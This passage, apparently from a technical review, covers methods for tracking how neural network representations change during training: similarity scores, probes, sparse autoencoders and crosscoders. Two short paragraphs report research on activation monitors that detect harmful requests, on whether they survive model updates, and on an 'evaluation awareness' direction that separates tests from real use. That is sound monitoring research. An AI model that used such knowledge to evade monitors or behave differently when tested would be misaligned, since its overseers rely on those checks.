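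The researchers conclude that shared input statistics and architecture drive the resemblance more than the final solution to the task does. Networks trained without labels showed the same early rise, which supports this conclusion. The timing alone is weaker evidence, because one epoch of ImageNet, the larger of their two image datasets, contains more than a million pictures, enough to learn much of the task. The researchers did not measure when within that epoch the similarity arose. They also warn that their measures may miss subtle later changes that matter for the task.

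The lowest layers of these image networks were already similar before training, because an untrained early layer is close to a linear function of the image. Training changed them little. Lower layers may therefore settle first partly because they have less to change, and a curve of similarity to the final state can't distinguish this from fast learning.

### When the scores mislead

Ding and colleagues tested whether the measures detect a loss of useful information. They took activations from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted principal components (uncorrelated directions ranked by variance), starting with the smallest. As they deleted more, they used a probe to predict from the remaining activations whether a film review was positive. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured distance between the original and reduced activations exceeded the noise floor, the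 usual distance between BERT models trained from different seeds.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half its advantage over chance before CKA detected anything unusual. High-variance directions dominate the CKA score. In the toy network, deleting shape from the original activation (2c, s) would leave CKA at 0.97 and Procrustes similarity at 0.89.

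PWCCA did best in this test but failed another. Ding and colleagues compared layers within one BERT model and between two models trained from different seeds. The PWCCA distance between the two models' seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. This sensitivity to the seed makes PWCCA a poor choice for comparing separate runs. Procrustes distance performed consistently well across their tests, so it is a reasonable default unless another measure suits the question better.

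CKA can also fall drastically when hardly anything has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered two identical sets of activations and moved a group of inputs in one set further and further in a single direction. If the group makes up a share r of the inputs, at most half, CKA approaches

r/(1 − r) · ‖m‖²/s · √D,

where m is the average activation of the group before the move, s is the average squared length of all activations, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. Suppose the group is a single input out of 1,000, its activation has a typical length, and D is 25. Then CKA approaches 5/999, or about 0.005, although 999 activations are exactly where they were.

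Such outliers occur in practice, for example at the opening token that the Gemma replication left out. Davari and colleagues also note that earlier work using CKA found the later layers of very large image networks strikingly similar, and that a follow-up traced this similarity to a few dominant data points. Repeating a comparison without the most extreme inputs would reveal such cases.

Moving a whole class of inputs can have the same effect. Davari and colleagues proved that one can push two classes apart so that the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margin, while CKA falls towards the limit above. They also trained networks to raise or lower their CKA scores with little change in behaviour. Researchers who find a low CKA score therefore need to check which inputs moved, and in what direction, before saying that the network has learned something new.

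Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the scores. If X and Y contain only independent random numbers, with n rows (inputs) and p columns (neurons) each, linear CKA is about p/(n + p) instead of zero. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.80. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that width also inflates scores when the two representations share some structure. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates scores further, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

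Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. One shuffles the rows of Y so that they no longer belong to the same inputs as the rows of X, computes the score, and repeats this some 200 times. Let τ be the value that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. The calibrated score is

max((score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

so a raw score of 0.9 with τ = 0.8 becomes 0.5. If the reported result is the best match among many layers, every shuffle has to include the same search. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the source of an earlier correction by formula, applies to CKA only; on CKA, Gröger and colleagues' method gives closely matching results.

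The formula from that 2024 paper needs no shuffling, so it is quicker when CKA is the only measure in use. Shuffling works for any measure, so Gröger and colleagues could use it to recheck the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and for Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest inputs are the same in both models. The models increasingly matched in which inputs are close to each other, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry matched.

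Two checkpoints of one model will nearly always pass the shuffling test because they are related. The noise floor from neutral training or repeated seeds is a more demanding baseline for judging how much a model has changed. Calibration is more useful for comparing changes across model sizes. Without it, a wider model can seem to have changed less only because its similarity scores start from a higher chance level.

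Similarity estimates also become more stable with more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 pictures, while a version focused on close neighbours still varied slightly with 30,000. The kind of input also affects measured similarity. When Kapoor and colleagues showed separately trained image networks sketches, silhouettes and otherwise altered pictures, the networks' early layers were about as similar to each other as they were on unaltered pictures, but their later layers were less similar.

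### Lazy and rich learning

Researchers distinguish two ways a network can improve at a task. In lazy learning, the features barely change and the readout adapts to them, while in rich learning the features change to suit the task. Case B of the toy network resembles lazy learning, and case A resembles rich learning.

A common test uses the tangent kernel. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let ∇f(x) list how much that output changes per small change in each weight. The tangent kernel is

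K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

and it describes how strongly a small training step on x′ also changes the answer to x. In strictly lazy learning, the weights move so little that the output stays close to a linear function of them, and K hardly changes. One therefore computes K for a fixed set of inputs before and after training and compares the two tables, for instance with CKA. A simpler test divides the size of the change in the weights by their initial size. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, discuss both.

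The tangent kernel can register a change that the activations don't show. Suppose the toy network has one weight u below each hidden number and one readout weight w above it, so that its output is w₁u₁c + w₂u₂s. Then

K(x, x′) = (u₁² + w₁²)cc′ + (u₂² + w₂²)ss′.

The factors for colour and shape are 5 and 2 before training, 2 and 5 after training in case A, and 5 and 10 after training in case B. CKA between the old and new kernels is 0.69 in case A and 0.75 in case B. Case B is lazy in the sense that its features stay fixed, but it fails the tangent-kernel test because tripling a readout weight also triples the effect of the weight below it. Freezing the lower weights, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they retrained only the last layer, removes those weights' contribution to K, which then stays constant.

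The scale of the initial weights strongly affects which regime a network enters. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) illustrates this with a small network that has to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which no linear readout of the raw inputs can do. With large initial weights, the hidden layer already mixes the inputs in many random ways, so the network learns quickly because it only has to find a suitable readout. With small initial weights, it learns more slowly, and its hidden weights turn to point at the four possible input patterns.

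The many random mixtures in lazy learning make it easy to learn a new rule by training a new readout. Rich learning produces simpler representations, which are more robust and tend to generalise better.

### Comparing the two regimes with human brains

Flesch and colleagues also review an experiment that compared both regimes with human brain activity. Participants learned which trees to plant in each of two gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness, but only leafiness determined whether a tree would grow in one garden, and only branchiness in the other. The researchers trained networks on a simplified version of the task, some with large initial weights and some with small ones. As in RSA, they then compared the distances between each network's representations with those in brain scans.

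The lazy networks kept the layout of the inputs, a grid of leafiness by branchiness, in both gardens. The rich networks compressed whichever property was irrelevant in the current garden and represented the relevant properties on two planes at right angles. Activity in parts of the participants' parietal and prefrontal cortex resembled that of the rich networks, while early visual cortex kept the grid.

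The scans were taken after training, so they show that these areas ended up with an arrangement like that of rich learning, but not how it developed. Recordings from monkeys doing a task with two memories fit lazy learning better. Their neural activity varied in nearly as many dimensions as the task allowed, which suggests that neurons mixed all the relevant variables. Flesch and colleagues consider it unclear when the brain uses each scheme, but they cite a modelling study that suggests the task matters. Networks in that study developed structured representations when the same input called for different responses in different contexts, and unstructured ones when it did not.

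### Different kinds of rich learning

Two networks can both learn richly and still change in different ways. To distinguish them, Chou and colleagues treat the activations for all inputs of one class as a cloud of points and measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Their measure, called manifold capacity, is higher when the clouds remain separable in fewer dimensions. It is approximately

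capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and D is the number of dimensions in which each cloud extends. With R = 1 and D = 10, capacity is 0.2. Halving D doubles it to 0.4, and so does shrinking R to about 0.58, so equal gains in capacity can come from different changes in geometry.

Chou and colleagues found such differences in recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience. Networks whose initial connections had a simple, low-rank structure changed more during training than the others, which would normally count as richer learning. But they had started with less capacity, and all the networks ended with about the same amount. The low-rank networks also ended with larger clouds in fewer dimensions. A measure of total change would not have shown the differences in initial capacity or final geometry.

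Chou and colleagues also distinguish at least four stages of rich learning in the geometry of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy levelled off early and did not reveal these stages. The clouds first contracted, then became more aligned with each other, then moved apart, and finally settled as their centres became even less aligned.

When Chou and colleagues pushed this classifier far into the rich regime, where its features changed more, it stayed accurate on CIFAR-10. But a new linear readout trained on the same features to recognise CIFAR-100 classes, which the network had never learned, did far worse than at moderate richness. The clouds for the new classes had grown in radius. The new readout also failed in ResNet-18, where the clouds had instead spread into more dimensions. Manifold capacity requires labelled classes, and Chou and colleagues tested it mainly on the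 last layers of fairly small networks, leaving transformers to future work.

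## Measuring what can be read out at each checkpoint

The new readout that Chou and colleagues trained on their classifier's features served as a probe. Similarity scores summarise all of a layer's activity, whereas a probe's score measures how well a single property, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, can be read from it. Probes at a series of checkpoints can therefore show roughly when each property became readable.

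### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher needs inputs with known labels, say 500 true and 500 false statements. The network processes each statement with its weights fixed, and the researcher records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the direction w and the threshold b until the estimates fit the labels. The score comes from statements that were not in the probe's training set. It is usually the accuracy or the AUC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher estimate than a random false one (0.5 means guessing, 1 means perfect). A quicker method uses the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones as w.

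Related inputs have to stay on the same side when the researcher splits the data. Many of Laubrock's AI-written texts shared a topic with a human original, so Laubrock kept all texts from one original together. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by recognising topics.

### Retraining the probe or carrying it forward

At the next checkpoint, the researcher can train a new probe to test whether the information is there, or reuse the old one to test whether the network still stores it in the same way.

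In the toy network, the hidden activation (2c, s) carries colour c and shape s. A colour probe learns the direction (1, 0) and is always right. In case A, training changes the activation to (c, 2s), and in case B it changes only the readout. In case C, training swaps the two numbers to give (s, 2c). Both readout weights are 1, so the swap doesn't change the sum or the answer.

| | Hidden activation | Retrained colour probe | Carried-over colour probe | Answer follows |
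|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2c, s) | 100% | 100% | colour |
| Case A | (c, 2s) | 100% | 100% | shape |
| Case B | (2c, s) | 100% | 100% | shape |
| Case C | (s, 2c) | 100% | 50% | colour |

Shape probes give the same percentages. The retrained probes read both properties perfectly throughout, so they don't detect the change in reliance in cases A and B. The carried-over probes don't detect it either, and they fail only in case C, where the network behaves exactly as before.

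If only the carried-over probe fails, the information has moved. If a retrained probe also fails, a linear probe can no longer find the information at that layer. A carried-over probe can also fail for a trivial reason, such as a shift in all activations that makes the old threshold b wrong. Laubrock rescaled each checkpoint's activations by their own mean and spread to test the direction alone.

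### Guarding against probes that learn the property themselves

A high score may come more from the probe than from the network. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that small neural networks used as probes scored far higher than linear probes, even on an untrained language model. In some cases they scored almost as high on the untrained model as at any later checkpoint. Linear probes can also score well before training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found that theirs scored more than 60 out of 100 on parts of speech in an untrained model. An untrained network still gives each word a recognisable activation, so a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

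A control task measures how well a probe can memorise labels. In Hewitt and Liang's original version (2019), each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 70% on the control would have a selectivity of 25 points. Researchers should repeat the control task at every checkpoint, because accuracy on the real task may rise simply because the activations have made memorisation easier.

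Description length takes the probe's complexity into account. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message contains a probe and whatever the receiver still needs to recover the labels. Its length in bits is

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | h)] + KL(β ‖ γ).

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels y given the probe, averaged over probes drawn from a distribution β that training produces. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, which grows as β moves away from a simple starting distribution γ. Without a probe, 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 152 bits. If the probe takes 100 bits, the total is 252. A more complex probe might reach 0.99 and need only about 15 bits for the labels, but if it takes 600 bits, the total is 615. The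 first probe's lower total makes it better evidence that the activations represent the property in a simple form, even though the second probe fits the labels better.

Neither guard rules out that the label can be predicted from the input's words alone. Laubrock's probes separated human from AI chat messages with a median d′ of 1.35, but a classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 1.73. The probe score therefore didn't show that the models had computed anything about authorship beyond the words in the messages.

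### Early evidence on the order of learning

The two studies from 2021 and 2023 established how to track probe results through training, but they are now mainly of historical interest because they used small models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

Liu and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights, and tested about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. Linear probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It improved little on many reasoning tests. It compared the sizes of objects no better than chance, and on a test of words like "always" and "never" it did best before training. Models trained on different kinds and amounts of text learned these abilities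 in much the same order.

The researchers trained probes only for the linguistic properties. For facts, they checked whether the model filled in the right word, so a fact may have been readable from the activations earlier. But the finding that the model learned language before facts doesn't depend on this difference. In another set of tests, which measured whether the model preferred grammatical sentences, it reached the 97% mark after 36% of training. The poor reasoning results come from a small model of that time and are weak evidence about today's models.

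Müller-Eberstein and colleagues followed nine tasks in five BERT models trained from different seeds. The first public checkpoint, at step 20,000, came too late to capture early learning on many tasks, so they reran the early training themselves and probed 290 checkpoints in all. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, out of 2 million, and those for parts of speech and topics came close to their final values in that period. Grammatical relations between words took until about step 100,000, and named entities continued to improve after that, especially people and organisations. The researchers attribute this to new names continuing to appear in the training data, while the set of pronouns is small and soon learned. Measuring description length also detected change that the scores did not, since the code for parts of speech kept getting shorter after the score had levelled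 off.

They also treated each probe as a subspace, the set of directions it reads. Let Q_A and Q_B hold perpendicular directions of length one that span two such subspaces. The angles between the subspaces are

θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(Q_AᵀQ_B),

where the σᵢ are singular values. For two probes with one direction each, this is the ordinary angle between them, 90° in case C. In BERT, subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next during the steep phase, and by 5° to 20° at the end. Early checkpoints were also much closer together in time, so the slowdown per step was even greater.

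Angles between models trained from different seeds exceeded 80°, as expected for models that don't share coordinates. Angles between tasks within one model are easier to interpret. Parts of speech and grammatical relations overlapped strongly, while topics were more separate. The overlaps were clearest between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and weakened later, when the tasks also moved to different layers.

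### Moral words, moral meaning and truth

Newer work on larger models shows how much the apparent order depends on the test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The task for each probe was to distinguish between two very similar sentences.

| What the probe had to detect | Example of a contrast | First checkpoint with 70% accuracy | Accuracy from words alone |
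|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 86% |
| Sentiment | excellent or terrible food | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to protect or to humiliate | 5,000 | 63% |
| Syntax | correct or scrambled word order | 6,000 | 59% |

The order in the third column is what the last column would predict, so these dates may show only how strongly single words reveal the answer. Reblitz-Richardson therefore relied on a transfer test for moral meaning, in which a probe trained on three types of sentence judged a fourth type that shared almost none of their key words. Accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to about 82% around step 9,000 and 85% in the finished model, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words. This result is much stronger evidence than the dates that the model combines words into a moral meaning.

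Probe accuracy for morally loaded words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there. To detect later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to make the probe fail. This amount fell from about 18 to 5 by step 36,000, but most of the fall came from a change in the size of the activations, not a loss of robustness. Relative to that size, the tolerated noise hardly changed (13.8 and 15.0).

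Truth seems to become readable more slowly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked why a model would represent truth at all. In their explanation, false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so recognising one helps to predict the next. They built training examples from two facts each, both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both replaced with random ones. With very many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is saves

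H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second fact. This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 at ρ = 0.99.

Even that small saving was enough to make truth linearly readable in a one-layer transformer at ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and truth became readable abruptly after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answer after a false statement. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases.

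In Ravfogel and colleagues' preliminary analysis of Pythia 6.9B, the phases were less distinct, as memorisation and the separation of true from false statements improved together for much of training. Between steps 1,000 and 20,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from under 1% to 66%, while the AUC of a probe for the truth of the preceding statements rose from 0.47 to 0.75. By the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83. The AUC was 0.38 in the untrained model, where one would expect about 0.5, so the dips and rises of a few hundredths between later checkpoints may be noise.

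An untrained network also helps check whether a probe will detect a truth direction where none exists. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. Their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, and all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights.

### Carried-over probes after further training

Some developers use probes to monitor models that they keep updating, so they have a practical reason to reuse old probes on new checkpoints. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models to detect harmful requests, personal data and two other properties, then updated the models. Storing the weights with less precision rarely made the probes worse. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases.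 Across all updates, AUC fell that much for 57% of the personal-data probes but only 8% of the refusal probes. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still in the models but represented differently.

Dingeto (2026) reports both kinds of failure in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. During continued training, the accuracy of carried-over probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map with a constant shift, fitted to pairs of old and new activations without labels, restored their accuracy. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, so measures that ignore rotation would have registered part of this change. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to make its activations match reconstructions of them. Freshly trained probes then lost accuracy too, but the model predicted text as well as before, so a test of its predictions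 would not have revealed the loss.

Some probes stay accurate for much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict a model's success on benchmark questions. One type, trained on the checkpoint at step 400,000 of Apertus 8B, still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. In other tests, the AUC of a second type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 at later checkpoints, so a probe's design affects how long it stays accurate.

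Comparing directions across checkpoints can show which training stage moved them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in Olmo 3 that separates tests from ordinary conversations. They averaged the differences within 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it it was talking to an AI evaluator. The directions after SFT and the two later stages were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosines with the base model's direction were only about 0.72 (44°) in the 7B model and 0.83 (34°) in the 32B model. So most of the change happened during SFT, which also made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate. How far a direction moves can also depend on the layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that, after RL, a task-related direction had stayed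 stable in early layers but rotated in the middle and late ones.

### What a rising score supports

Suppose a linear probe is retrained on the same layer at each checkpoint, and its AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during pretraining, while its score on a control task and the AUC of a classifier based on words alone stay level. This supports the claim that the property became easier to read linearly from that layer. It doesn't show that the information was absent before, since a nonlinear probe or a probe on another layer might have detected it earlier.

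The claim also covers only inputs like those in the test. When Laubrock applied a probe for AI-written newspaper texts to chat messages, it tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a median d′ of −0.46 in two Gemma 3 models and their post-trained versions. In the chat messages, human writing had more of the properties that marked AI writing in the newspaper texts.

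We can't tell from a rising or level probe score whether the model's use of the information has changed. Laubrock's probes distinguished true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers when the probe scores were already near their maximum. Heidari and colleagues found that the probe direction in Olmo 3 hardly changed after SFT, but at each later stage, adding it to the activations had a larger effect on the model's remarks about being tested.

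## Following individual features through pretraining

A probe can test only for a property that someone has already labelled, and during pretraining a model forms many features that nobody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It splits each activation into a few parts from a large learned dictionary, and researchers work out afterwards what each part represents. Following one part through training is harder than finding it, because a dictionary fitted to one checkpoint may not fit the next.

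### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. For an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b),

x̂ = Df + a,

where E, D, b and a are its weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry fᵢ is the strength of one latent, and the latent's direction dᵢ is the i-th column of D. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

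‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction, and the second keeps the number of active latents small. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ prevents the SAE from reducing the second term by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K strongest latents for each activation.

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, used this last version on a Japanese-English model. Their version had 32,768 latents for activations of 2,048 numbers, with 32 latents active at a time. They interpreted each latent by reading the texts on which it was most active. One latent was active in passages about the smell, colour or state of a substance, in both languages. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Researchers dispute how closely latents match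 the units that a network computes with.

### Why latent 500 has no counterpart

The numbering of an SAE's latents depends on its random initial weights, so latent 500 at one checkpoint does not correspond to latent 500 at the next. The two dictionaries may also divide the activations differently, in which case renumbering the latents is not enough to match them.

The toy network with colour c and shape s shows how this can happen. Its hidden activation (2c, s) takes four values: (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). One dictionary has a latent for each value of each feature. Reconstructing (2, −1) then takes a colour latent at strength 2 and a shape latent at strength 1, for a penalty of 3λ. Another dictionary has a latent for each combination of colour and shape, so the same activation takes one latent at strength √5, for a penalty of about 2.24λ. Both dictionaries have four latents and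 reconstruct every activation perfectly. If dictionary training produced the first at one checkpoint and the second at the next, the colour latents would seem to vanish even though the network had not changed.

The toy network is an unfavourable case for SAEs because both features are present in every input, whereas SAEs rely on most features being absent from most inputs. That assumption is more plausible for text, but the problem occurs in language models too. Inaba and colleagues note that a dictionary that is too large can split one concept into several latents, and one that is too small can merge several concepts into one latent.

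They trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints and compared the number of latents of each type, without matching individual latents across checkpoints. This takes little compute (about an hour per SAE on two A100 GPUs) and can show that a type became more common, but not what happened to any particular latent.

### Starting each dictionary from the last

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that starts each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one. Each latent therefore starts where it ended at the previous checkpoint, and a short round of training adapts it. For Pythia 410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 or 15 million. Over nearly 60 checkpoints, the total is about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE needed 300 million.

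The method assumes that activations change little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues show that a single training step moves an activation by at most about ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G limits the size of the gradient and L limits how strongly the activation responds to the weights. But they used only every fifth of Pythia's later checkpoints, so neighbouring checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart and the limit on movement between them is 5,000 times as large at a constant learning rate. In one small GPT-2 model, the activations for unrelated inputs became almost parallel early in training, and tracking was unreliable around that point.

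A latent can also keep its index while its meaning changes. One latent at first activated on the word "firm" in all its senses, including "hold firm" and "a firm mattress". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most were all about companies.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* argues that a dictionary inherited from an earlier checkpoint is badly suited to detecting new features. Early features might occupy latents that are then unavailable to later ones. Xu and colleagues had tested for a similar problem by starting from the finished model and working backwards, and they found the same overall course of feature formation. This suggests that average results don't depend much on the direction, but it doesn't show that both directions would assign the same history to an individual latent.

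A third option is to train a single SAE on activations from all checkpoints together, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* does. Each latent then has the same direction at every checkpoint. If a feature rotates, the SAE may represent it as one latent fading and another growing. This is a serious drawback for pretraining because feature directions rotate a long way.

### Crosscoders

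A crosscoder gives every checkpoint its own encoder and decoder but uses one list of latent strengths for all of them. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the design in 2024 to follow features across layers and to compare models. All checkpoints process the same text. If xₜ is the activation at checkpoint t for a given token, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜxₜ + b),

x̂ₜ = Dₜf + aₜ,

and training minimises

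Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖,

where dᵢₜ is the direction of latent i at checkpoint t. A latent's strength on an input is the same for all checkpoints, but its direction and the length of that direction can differ. If a feature is missing at one checkpoint, a long dᵢₜ would make the reconstruction worse and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length ‖dᵢₜ‖, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strong the feature is at that checkpoint.

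In the toy network, a latent for c = +1 could have the direction (2, 0) before training. After training, its direction would be (1, 0) in case A, where colour halves, and (0, 2) in case C, where the two hidden numbers swap places. The crosscoder therefore lets us distinguish weakening from rotation while following the same latent.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether decoder norms indicate feature strength. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict from the activations when a latent was active. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so latents with larger decoder norms tended to be easier to read from the activations.

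The drawback of a crosscoder is its size, which grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder has 98,304 latents and covers 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M, whose activations each have 768 numbers. Its encoders and decoders contain about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model itself. Using every second checkpoint halved the size of a smaller crosscoder and gave nearly the same results, with less detail about when changes happened.

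Crosscoders do not fully solve the correspondence problem either. Ge and colleagues found three latents that were all active on long repeated passages, each during a different part of training. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented this concept, but with larger dictionaries, more latents represented it over the course of training. Such splits were rare and mostly affected latents that are active often. When a latent suddenly disappears, the concept may therefore just have moved to another latent. In comparisons of two models, some latents also falsely appear specific to one of them.

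### At which checkpoint a latent matters

A large decoder norm shows that a feature is strong but doesn't show that the model relies on it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) also measured how much a model relies on a feature for subject–verb agreement, for example when choosing between "have" and "has" after "The octopi". They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layers of three models, using two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen around jumps in accuracy or large changes in the activations. In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64 and 2,000).

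To measure what a crosscoder misses, they replaced the real activations with reconstructions and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose.

| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens | Rise in loss at each |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo 1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM 1B | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

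The rise is small at most checkpoints, and Bayazit and colleagues consider the reconstructions good, but the rise of 0.54 for the finished Pythia model is substantial. If it was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gives the correct next token only about 58% of its normal probability, as a geometric average. Early checkpoints already predict poorly, so reconstruction errors do less damage to their predictions. A feature could therefore seem to be missing from the finished model because the crosscoder failed to capture it.

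For each latent and checkpoint, the researchers then estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much worse the model's choice of verb becomes when the latent is set to zero:

IE = m(latent at zero) − m(latent unchanged), with m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb).

Testing latents one by one would be slow, so they used gradients to estimate the effects of all of them at once. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

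RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|).

Latent 1067 in Pythia, which is active on the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", has its largest effect early in training. Its scores at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. Each score is the latent's effect at that checkpoint divided by the sum of its effects at all three. For example, effects of 0.79, 0.49 and 0.22 add up to 1.50, which gives a first score of 0.79/1.50, or 0.53. Removing the latent would then multiply the odds of the wrong verb by about 2.2 (e^0.79) at the first checkpoint and by 1.25 at the last. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", scores 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions scores 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Pythia seems to shift from relying on particular word endings to relying on broader grammatical classes, and the latents it relies on keep changing after its accuracy has levelled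 off.

RelIE scores don't reflect the overall size of a latent's effects or their sign. If the effects were ten times as large at every checkpoint, the scores would be the same, and a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score at both. The scores should therefore appear next to the signed effects.

Bayazit and colleagues also removed, one at a time, the ten most important latents for each task and compared the actual damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation with RelIE of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo for relative decoder norms. RelIE is an estimate of this damage, so its higher correlation is unsurprising, but the test shows that the gradient estimates are accurate for the largest effects.

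The scores of a latent for the word "man", 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, are harder to explain. The model may have stopped using the latent at 4 billion tokens and later started again, or another latent may have represented the word at that checkpoint, as in Ge and colleagues' example of repeated passages. Looking for latents with similar directions or top examples at that checkpoint would help to decide between these explanations.

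### Which features form first

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of latents in Pythia 160M and 6.9B. The first exists before training and consists largely of latents for single tokens, which even an untrained network can tell apart. These latents drop and recover around step 128, then slowly decline. The second, larger group starts forming around step 1,000, though Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so it could have started a few hundred steps earlier. The researchers saw the same two groups and a similar turning point in two other seeds of Pythia 160M and in a GPT-2 model, so the timing isn't specific to one run.

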